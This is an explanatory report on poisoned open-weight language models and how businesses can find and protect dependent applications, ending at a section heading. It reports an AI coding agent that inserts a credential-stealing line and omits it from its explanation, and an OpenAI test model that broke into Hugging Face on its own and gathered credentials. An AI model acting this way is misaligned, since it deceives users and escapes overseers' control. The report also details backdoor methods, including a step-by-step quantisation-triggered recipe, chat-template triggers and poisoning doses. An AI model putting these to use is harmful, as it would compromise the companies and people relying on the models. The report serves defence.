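# Poisoned open-source language models: finding and protecting the business applications that depend on them

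## What a poisoned open model is and how a business comes to depend on one

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train the model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. In pre-training, software runs an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, through the model and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to improve the predictions. These numbers, called weights or parameters, hold what the model has learned. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that adjusts the weights further on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that the model follows instructions or handles the vocabulary of a particular trade.

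Some developers keep their model's weights private and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights as files that anyone can download and run. Models published this way are open-weight, but most people call them "open-source", even though they are usually less open than that term implies. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also publishes a definition for AI. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Releasing only the weights does not meet this definition. Meta promotes its Llama models as open, but the news site The Decoder reported that they did not meet the criteria when the definition came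 out in 2024.

For a company worried about poisoning, the information about training data matters most, because without it nobody outside the developer can look for planted material. A model that fully complies with the definition may still be poisoned, because the definition allows a developer to describe data that it cannot share and does not require anyone to have checked the data for tampering.

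### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour an attacker chose. It can happen in pre-training or fine-tuning, and can require only a small number of planted documents. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a date, a topic or a kind of file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned "conditional instruction" to carry out the attacker's chosen activity if the trigger phrase appears.

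Suppose a wholesaler uses a language model to summarise supplier contracts, and an attacker has trained that model to leave out the penalty clause whenever a contract contains the words "seasonal adjustment schedule". It summarises all other contracts accurately, so it does well in the wholesaler's trials. If staff feed it 200 contracts with the phrase and 180 of the summaries lack the penalty clause, the attack success rate is 90%. Because the rate counts only inputs that contain the trigger, a backdoor with a very high attack success rate may surface once a year, or never, in ordinary use.

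### Four faults that people confuse

A warning that a model is "poisoned" or "malicious" can refer to any of four faults. These occur in different places, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

| Fault | Where it sits | Can a file scanner see it? | Does replacing the model cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour learned from planted data | The weights | No | Yes, unless the replacement descends from the same poisoned model |
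| Malicious code | The model file, or the code that loads it | Often, but not always | Only if the code has never run |
| False documents | The company's own search store | No | No |
| Altered chat template | A small program supplied with the weights | Only if the scanner reads templates | Yes, and replacing the template alone is enough |

File scanners look for known malware and suspicious instructions, but a learned backdoor contains neither. As Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* explains, a malicious model may differ from a benign one only by a subtle change in its numerical weights, and no one can find a conditional instruction by reading those numbers. Evidence of a backdoor therefore has to come from the model's behaviour.

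Malicious code runs on the company's machine when software loads the model, before anyone has typed a question. One way to deliver it is through pickle, a common file format for weights. A pickle file stores data as a list of instructions for the loading program to carry out, and an attacker can add instructions to the list. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for models, scans every file for malware, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It also displays the outside functions that each pickle file calls, though its *Pickle Scanning* warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof".

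Avoiding pickle files does not remove the problem, because many models come with Python code and cannot run without it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with such code across five hubs. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face need it. A company that bans such code therefore cannot use many of the leading models.

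Attackers use this opening. On 24 November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a fake Llama model whose settings file directed the loader to credential-stealing code, which would run before any weights were read. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the same account returned five hours later with a "model" that had no weights and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Loading software normally asks the user to approve supplied code, but Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reported three flaws that let a malicious repository get around this safeguard. Once the code has run, deleting the model is not enough, because the attacker still has the stolen credentials and the machine needs the same treatment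 as after any other intrusion.

Many business applications search a store of company documents for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Someone who can write to the store can plant a false price list or an instruction disguised as ordinary text. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that models cannot reliably tell authoritative instructions from the content of retrieved documents. The model itself is unchanged, and a new one would receive the same planted passages, so the fix is to find and remove them.

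The term "data poisoning" adds to the confusion. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, part of a widely used list of security risks from a non-profit foundation, extends the term to data that an application converts into numerical vectors, which is how many search stores hold their documents. A response team warned of "data poisoning" in this wider sense could replace a sound model and leave the false documents in the search store.

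### Chat templates: a fault outside the weights

Fogel and colleagues' paper is mainly about the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text the model receives, with markers to show which parts come from the user and which from the operator. It runs before every reply. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. An attacker can download a clean model, add fewer than ten lines to its template and upload the result, without changing the weights or having access to the training data.

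The added lines check whether the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase. If it does, the template places the attacker's instruction at the top of the prompt, above the company's own instructions. Otherwise, the prompt is identical to the one the original template would have produced. Fogel and colleagues call this an inference-time backdoor, where inference means running a model as opposed to training it. Like a learned backdoor, it has a trigger, but it doesn't change what the model has learned.

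They tested the method on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the trigger, "please answer precisely". The hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers. With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Either one alone changed it by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers read well. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the original template answered that he was to enter the priesthood. With the altered template and the trigger, it answered that he was to become a medical doctor.

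In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded, on average, 90% of the time for a visible link, 81% for one hidden in the page's code and 67% for one in encoded form. The researchers then repeated the work on three of the models with four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), which are the programs that load and run a model. The results shifted by less than 5% on average, so changing the engine offers no protection.

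The fall in accuracy measures how far the models complied with the instruction. Training had taught them to follow instructions in the position where this one appeared, which helps to explain why the method worked across so many model families. Models that were better at following instructions also tended to be easier to exploit, although the study does not establish that one causes the other.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned file whose results the researchers documented. Those scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and a template is plain text made of ordinary commands. Because it is plain text, a defender can extract the template and compare it line by line with the one that the model's original developer published. This comparison produces false alarms when someone has customised a template for good reasons. Automated scanners that search for suspicious patterns can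 instead miss a poisoned template, because an attacker can encode the trigger phrase to avoid them. Pillar Security, where Fogel and Cohen work, sells scanning for this fault (Fogel, 2026, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*), but a defender can do the line-by-line comparison without buying anything.

At the start of 2026, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examined the templates of roughly 156,000 GGUF files on Hugging Face, found none malicious and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". That was no longer true by 26 November, when Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the hub and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

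Three of the five models targeted agents, which are language models with the software, tools, memory and permissions that let them act. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the trigger was the phrase "What is", after which the template instructed the agent to download and run a script. In the other two models, the attacker had added a Windows program for remotely controlling the victim's computer to the end of the model file, a part that inference engines never read. Days after the upload, the attacker rewrote the templates so that each answer would open with a command for the user to copy. Running that command unpacked the hidden program. A single file can therefore contain both an altered template and malicious code.

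Five repositories in more than three million is a very low rate, but the scan looked for altered templates and hidden bytes, so it doesn't show how many models carry learned backdoors.

### From a public hub to a business application

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models. A hub also cannot remove copies already downloaded to people's machines. Companies acquire such copies in several ways.

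The most direct way for a business to depend on an open model is to host it, which means downloading the model, running it on the company's own servers and connecting applications to it. The file may still not come from the original developer. Developers typically publish full-size weights, and other people compress them into GGUF files and upload them again. Fogel and colleagues point out that users treat high download counts as an informal sign of safety, and that GGUF files carry no signature or build record to show who changed what.

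A company can also choose an open model from a cloud provider's catalogue and let the provider run it. The company then never handles the model file, and its records may contain only a service name and an invoice. Some providers check the models they offer. Microsoft, for example, scans high-visibility models in its Foundry catalogue for malware, which can detect malicious code but not harmful behaviour encoded in the weights.

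A model's origin is harder to see once a company has fine-tuned it in-house. Li and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which practitioners download an open model, train it further on private data and put the result into service. Owen-Jackson's *How cyber criminals are compromising AI software supply chains* gives the example of a customer service chatbot that a firm trains on its past correspondence with customers. The downloaded model is the base model, and the chatbot's model is a derived model, which may inherit a backdoor from its base. The derived model will probably have a new name, and staff may come to regard it as the company's own.

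A supplier's product can hide the model it runs on. A software firm may build a contract-review service on an open model and sell it under its own brand name, leaving the customer with no model file to inspect. Unless the supplier discloses which model it uses, the customer will have difficulty telling whether a warning about a poisoned model applies to the service.

Agents make any of these routes more dangerous, because a fault in the model can lead to an action. Fogel and colleagues ran OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, on a model with an altered template. When the developer asked the agent to "make it production ready", it tidied up the web application as requested and inserted a line that loaded the attacker's script. Its explanation to the developer omitted that line. When someone opened the finished application, the script sent login credentials to the attacker,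 so the harm could reach people who had never used the model.

### Exposed and affected applications

An application is exposed if it runs on the suspected model or on a model derived from it. Records of who uses which model can establish exposure, sometimes within hours. An exposed application is affected if an examination of the particular copy it runs on finds the backdoor.

The November attack illustrates the gap, although the fault there lay in the template and the attached program. ThreatRoundup notes that, for the two models with the hidden Windows program, copies downloaded before 26 November contain the program but lack the template change that triggers it. Two companies could therefore record the same model name but hold files that behave differently.

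Exposure is reason enough to restrict what an application can do and to examine its model. If a company waits for proof before doing anything, a real backdoor stays in service while the tests run. But a company that treats every exposed application as affected will shut down services that work properly and may tell customers about a compromise that never reached them. An application remains exposed even if a test finds nothing, since the testers may not have tried the right trigger.

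## How an open model gets poisoned and how little it takes

An attacker can poison an open model at four points: when its developer gathers web text for pre-training, when someone fine-tunes it on a shared dataset, when someone trains it on recordings of agents at work, and after release, when anyone can upload an altered copy. The attacker needs a different kind of access at each point, and different people have a chance to notice the attack.

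| Point of entry | What the attacker must control | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pre-training | Pages that the developer will collect | The developer; outsiders only if the developer publishes the data |
| Shared fine-tuning dataset | Some of the examples in it | The dataset's maintainers and any team that trains on it |
| Recorded agent behaviour | Some of the recordings, or a website or tool that the agent uses while someone records it | The team that makes or buys the recordings |
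| Altered copy or adapter | An account on a model hub | The hub, or a user who compares the copy with the original |

### Web text gathered for pre-training

Most pre-training text comes from the public web, so an attacker needs access only to pages that the developer will collect, not to the developer's systems. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pre-training dataset.

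In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so larger models would be harder to poison under that assumption. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), 0.1% would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data or only on the number of poisoned documents.

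The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

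The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a pick among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

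With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size and amount of clean text tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. It failed with 100 documents. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the extra text did not weaken the attack, and the backdoor took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each case. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the larger ones, according to charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

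The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. In the largest corpus, which had 260 billion tokens, that is 0.00016%, or about one token in every 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model trained on its standard 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high, but this gave the attacker no advantage.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They resumed training from the halfway point of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developer has published its training data and intermediate versions. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whether those examples made up 0.1% or 5% of the new training data. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely caused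 the switch, so a tester who guessed a nearly correct phrase would probably have found nothing.

These results do not show that 250 poisoned documents are enough for every attack. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, but it would be a strange choice for an attack on a business, because the first employee to see it would report it. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. The study does show, at least for simple backdoors in models of the size tested, that a huge training set does not dilute the poison enough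 to stop it working.

Anthropic argues that it is harder for an attacker to get chosen text into a developer's training data at all than to supply enough of it, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The developer's choice of sources is therefore an important defence.

Reading samples of the data is a much weaker safeguard. If the documents in the largest corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents. An automated filter for random text would do better against this particular attack, but it would miss poison written in fluent prose. Souly and colleagues also cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who made a model learn a response to a specific prompt without including that prompt and response in the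 training text, so a developer who searched the data for the planted behaviour would have found nothing.

### Shared fine-tuning datasets

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than a pre-training corpus, and many developers reuse public ones. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* suggests that an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. Souly and colleagues add that developers often hire outside contractors to write examples, and that an attacker could join a contractor's staff. They note that researchers have done less work on whether this is feasible than on whether web text can be poisoned.

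The researchers also tested a more harmful attack than making a model produce gibberish. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with dangerous requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a public service. This finding applies when poisoned examples are mixed randomly with clean ones, as usually happens when a team shuffles a dataset before training. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused dangerous requests, and it did about as well on standard tests of ability as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

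A team that fine-tunes its own model can inspect every example in the fine-tuning dataset, unlike a team that receives a pre-trained or fine-tuned model without its data. But inspection catches a poisoned example only if the example looks wrong to the person or program checking it, and an experiment with agents suggests that it often won't.

### Recorded agent behaviour

Developers train agents on step-by-step recordings of tasks, which include what the agent observed and did. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly have a powerful model, the teacher, carry out tasks on websites or with software tools, then fine-tune a cheaper model, the student, on the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to attack this process. An attacker can supply poisoned recordings, publish a base model that already contains a backdoor,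 or tamper with a website or tool that the teacher uses.

The researchers used two standard test environments. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer service for a simulated retailer or airline, and in WebArena, it works on realistic websites. In the main experiments, the backdoor made the agent send the user's details or goal to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared in something it read, such as a web page. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the call to the attacker's address.

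**Poisoned recordings.** The attacker poses as a data supplier. For τ-Bench, the researchers added poisoned recordings to about 4,000 clean ones. Forty had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. On WebArena, where the dataset held 45,000 steps of web browsing, about 225 poisoned samples was the lowest number that had any effect, and with 454 the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Going by the τ-Bench figures, a defender who removed 60 of the 100 poisoned recordings would have defeated the attack without finding the rest.

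Finding even that many is difficult. The researchers screened the data with four guardrail models, language models trained to flag harmful content, and each caught less than 8% of the poisoned samples. The one that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench data, because ordinary customer service involves addresses and card numbers. Whether it is wrong to send a customer's address depends on the destination and the task, and a general-purpose filter has little information about either.

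**A backdoored base model.** In this attack, the student's developer uses only clean data, but the downloaded model already contains a backdoor. After the model was fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. The researchers had implanted these backdoors using poisoned samples equal to 50% and 25% of the training data, so backdoors implanted with fewer poisoned samples might not last as well.

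**A tampered website or tool.** Without touching the dataset, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or in a tool's output. The teacher follows it while the developer's software records the session, and the recording enters the dataset as an example of good work. In the τ-Bench version, a tool that appeared to log compliance information returned the hidden instruction. The instruction contaminated 200 recordings, 5% of the total, and the student later leaked data in every test. In the WebArena version, automated judges discarded poor recordings, but 1,242 poisoned samples, 2.3% of the total, got through. The student leaked data 92% of the time.

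These two rates overstate the effect of poisoning, because the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, and some agents obey such instructions without any poisoning. The researchers found that the students already did so 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The poisoned training raised those rates to 100% and 92%.

Screening worked better in one of these cases. A guardrail model called AprielGuard flagged 69% of the poisoned web samples with no false alarms, probably because the hidden instruction appeared in the text it screened. Nearly 400 poisoned samples would still have remained in the dataset, more than the number at which they had started to have an effect. On τ-Bench, the same model caught only 10%.

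Performance tests did not reveal the tampering either. The τ-Bench student completed 44% of its tasks after training on the tampered recordings, up from 23% before any fine-tuning, so a buyer comparing the two would have preferred the compromised agent.

The backdoors were hardest to spot when they fitted in with normal work. When the researchers made the agent go to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which any operator would notice. Replacing the natural phrase used as the trigger with a random-looking string of codes cut the success rate on WebArena from 98% to 8% at the same dose. An agent that cannot send data to an outside address cannot leak it this way, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that a backdoor could instead delete records, change permissions or send email through an approved connection.

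Coding agents usually have wide permissions on a developer's machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can hijack these agents. The attacker may then be able to run commands on the victim's computer, which is called remote code execution. The paper covers attacks on post-training, the stages of training that follow pre-training, so a coding agent could be compromised even if its base model was sound.

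### Altered copies and adapters

An attacker can poison a public model without tampering with another organisation's data, by downloading the model, training it on a dataset they created and uploading the result under a plausible name. The upload may be a complete model or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded with it.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes poisoning five open models this way. The models came from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM and had between 8 billion and 117 billion parameters. The trigger was a file from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When asked to repair a security flaw in such a file, the model was to add one extra line of code along with the repair, but in any other project it was to make only the repair. Mada trained an adapter for each model, mostly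 on 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the extra line. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30 in computing.

Mada then tested each model on 941 repair requests. All five inserted the line for all 613 requests that involved Linux kernel code and for none of the other 328, some of which involved other operating systems' kernels. The repairs were correct every time. The extra line typically appeared a few lines into a function, where it looked like a leftover debugging statement. A reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved the change.

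Nearly a third of the examples were poisoned, a far higher share than in the pre-training experiments, but an attacker who writes the whole dataset can choose any share. The perfect scores came from a narrow test. Most of the kernel requests involved files absent from the training data, but there were only four such files, and every request took the same form. The extra line only printed the word "Hacked", whereas an attacker would want to insert a subtle vulnerability, which might be harder to teach. Mada's employer, AISLE, also sells a security product that runs on open models and says it is developing defences against such backdoors.

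Another demonstration used even fewer examples. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity specialist, altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). A Russian news article, *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?") (Antipov, 2026), gives more detail. Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when explicitly told to switch back. Ten more training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in response to new prompts and in subject areas the examples had not covered.

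Antipov calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger and gives no success rate. Ordinary testing is more likely to expose a model that regularly writes flawed code than one that does so only when triggered. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones. Boisvert and colleagues saw a similar pattern on τ-Bench, where the same dose of poison succeeded 47% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model and over 99% of the time in models with 7 billion or more. These results give companies no reason to expect a bigger model to be safer.

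Antipov also describes a model built by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at Origin. When the model worked on drug development, it quietly sent data out through an email tool. Because the trigger was a topic, a pharmaceutical company would set it off during ordinary work, while most other users never would.

Attackers can also tamper with a model without using training data. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers turned a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units whose connections the weights describe. A company that downloaded the edited copy would face the same problem as one that downloaded a model trained on poisoned data.

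Anyone can check whether a copy of a model is identical to the file that the original developer published. A mismatch is alarming if the uploader claims to have changed nothing, but it proves little for fine-tuned and compressed versions, which are supposed to differ from the original. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) stated that the industry lacked tools to detect tampering or backdoors reliably, even in open-weight models. Microsoft has since reported that the most capable AI agents can identify anomalous edits to a model's weights, but those edits changed only a handful of neurons and may stand out more than the diffuse changes left by fine-tuning.

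### What has happened outside the laboratory

The most serious known breach of a model hub began with a malicious dataset. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. One let a dataset supply its own loading code, and the other let a template in a settings file run as a program. From the first machine it compromised, the intruder gained wider control, collected credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

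The intrusion ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July, as Willison recounts. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also verified that the software packages it publishes were clean. The statement about models is weaker than the one about packages, because a search for evidence of tampering can miss an altered file.

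The dataset carried code that attacked the computers processing it. No model learned anything from it, so this was not data poisoning, but it came close to a serious risk for every company that downloads open models. An intruder who could rewrite files on the hub could put an altered model on the developer's own page. Users who downloaded only from the official source would then receive the altered version, and comparing their file with the official one would not reveal the change.

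Fake repositories are a more common danger, and they can spread quickly. Hive Security describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's and delivered malware. It reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before its removal, though it is unknown how many of those led to an infection. The hostile models that researchers found on the hub in November 2026 relied on altered chat templates and malicious programs. In none of these cases had an attacker trained malicious behaviour into the weights.

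As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a widely used open model being poisoned through its training data. The newsletter siliconsandstudio reports that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen its neuron-editing technique used in a real attack. Mada says that poisoning "has already happened in the wild", but the example given is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which someone altered a model to give false answers and uploaded it to a public hub.

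It is hard to know how reassuring the small number of known cases should be. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, suggests that survivorship bias may explain it, because the most successful operations go unnoticed, victims are reluctant to publicise a compromise, and attackers have no reason to. The bias is probably stronger for backdoors than for malware, since file scanners cannot detect backdoors. But attackers may also have had little reason to plant them. Malicious code can steal passwords within minutes of a download, whereas a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if a business adopts the model, gives it access to something valuable and eventually supplies the trigger. Backdoors become more attractive to attackers as more companies build agents on open models.

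## Which derived models inherit the backdoor

Most companies don't run an open model exactly as its developer published it. They compress it to fit cheaper hardware, train it further, attach an adapter, merge it with other models or use it to train a smaller one. Some of these processes weaken a backdoor, while others leave it intact. An attacker who expects a particular process can also design a backdoor that stays dormant until someone applies that process to the model.

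### Exact copies

An exact copy has the same weights as the original and therefore the same backdoor, even under a different name. A company can check whether two files are identical by comparing their hashes, which are short codes computed from the files' contents. Files with different hashes can still contain the same weights, because editing the chat template in a file also changes its hash.

The same model files can still produce different behavior, because some software compresses the weights as it loads them. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an agent that ran from the same files at 16-bit and 4-bit precision. When asked to calculate the return on an investment, the 16-bit version called the right tool and stopped. The 4-bit version made the same call, then called a second tool that the task did not need. It did this in all ten runs, but randomness was turned off, so ten runs are little better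 evidence than one. Two applications whose model files have matching hashes may therefore need separate tests if they load the files differently.

### Compressed copies

The most common form of compression is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16. The simplest method divides each weight by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies it by the step size again. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2.

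Compression methods are designed to preserve a model's behaviour, and they tend to preserve backdoors too. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on models that process both images and text. In one content-moderation model, the backdoor still worked every time when the model was compressed to 8 or 4 bits. In a model that reads text in images, the backdoor worked 96% of the time at 4 bits. At 8 bits it stopped working, but the model's ordinary answers also went wrong. Several other backdoored models became useless when compressed, while the unedited models compressed without trouble. AI agents had planted these backdoors by editing the weights directly, so backdoors learned from poisoned data may not break models in the same way.

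A backdoor may also appear only after compression. *ReQOR* (2026) calls this a quantisation-conditioned backdoor and points out that it needs no trigger in the input, because the compression acts as the trigger. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built such backdoors in three steps:

1. Train a malicious model.
2. For each weight, calculate the range of values that round to the same number. With a step of 0.1, everything between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2.
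3. Retrain the model on clean examples, and whenever a weight leaves its range, move it back to the nearest edge.

At full precision, the finished model behaves as it was trained to on the clean examples. When compressed, it becomes the malicious model from the first step, because every weight still rounds to the same number as it did in that model.

The researchers applied the method to two English-to-Ukrainian translation models, each with just over a billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to swap the words for friend and enemy in military messages. Neither model swapped any at full precision, but at 8 bits one swapped 56% of these words and the other 83%. At 4 bits, they swapped 82% and 85%. The messages were synthetic and formulaic, which may have made the swap easier to learn. The attack lowered the models' general translation scores by five or six points at full precision, so a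 buyer with strict standards might have rejected them.

The attacker does not have to know exactly how a user will compress the model, but a wrong guess can ruin the attack. Dardini and colleagues prepared models for 8-bit compression and then compressed them to 4 bits. One translation model still swapped 46% of the words in a 4-bit format called NF4, but only 5% in two other 4-bit formats. The second model swapped about 6% or fewer in all three. A clean result in one format is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean in another, even if both use the same number of bits.

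GGUF files are vulnerable too. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) attacked the methods used to compress models into this format. These methods adjust their step sizes to each block of weights, so an attacker cannot calculate exactly how far each weight can change without altering the compressed model. The paper estimated these ranges from the difference between each weight and its rounded value. One altered model could misbehave in any of nine GGUF formats. In the main results, the compressed models produced insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision models, inserted chosen content 85.0 points more often and refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often.

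In this kind of attack, a volunteer can download a model that passes every test, compress it and unknowingly upload a harmful copy. If a compressed copy has a backdoor, investigators should also suspect the full-precision model it came from, even if that model tests clean, and every other compressed copy of it.

Pruning also compresses a model, but by removing weights instead of rounding them. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) attacked models that users prune, then tested whether the attack survived further processing. Quantising a pruned model left the attack 85% to 128% as successful as before, so it sometimes made the attack stronger. Fine-tuning on general data did not remove the attack either.

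### Fine-tuned models

If none of the fine-tuning examples contains the trigger, the training doesn't directly teach the model to drop the planted response, although it may damage that response as a side effect.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an unusual trigger, the length of the input. A language model tracks each token's position so that it can tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and a backdoor can use the same information to respond to length. The researchers used a dataset of programming tasks to plant a backdoor that made the model reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. The boundary was blurred, with the model leaking the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens and every time at 67. It also leaked prompts that had not appeared in its training, so it had learned a general rule.

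The researchers then fine-tuned the compromised model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The attack still worked about 40% of the time afterwards. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base. A company that checked only this accuracy would have had no reason to suspect the model.

This result comes from one backdoor and one later task, and the trigger may have made the backdoor easier to weaken. News articles vary in length, so some of the training examples probably met the length condition and taught the model to respond normally to it. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues included such contradictory examples while planting a backdoor. Increasing these examples from 20 to 100 cut the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but only from 98% to 95% when it was a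 minimum length.

Fine-tuning data would seldom contain such contradictions for a rare trigger phrase. That may partly explain why the agent backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning, although the researchers also used far more poisoned data.

None of these rates is a reliable estimate for a different model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran a range of attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. For example, earlier work had reported that backdoors carried over almost perfectly from one language to another in larger models, but this transfer failed completely in the models of 1 billion to 4 billion parameters that they tested.

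The survey also found that fine-tuning on only harmless examples can make a model more likely to comply with dangerous requests, so a fine-tuned model that complies with them has not necessarily inherited a backdoor. Better evidence would be a clear difference between the model's responses with and without the trigger.

### Why 40% success is not a 40% chance of inheritance

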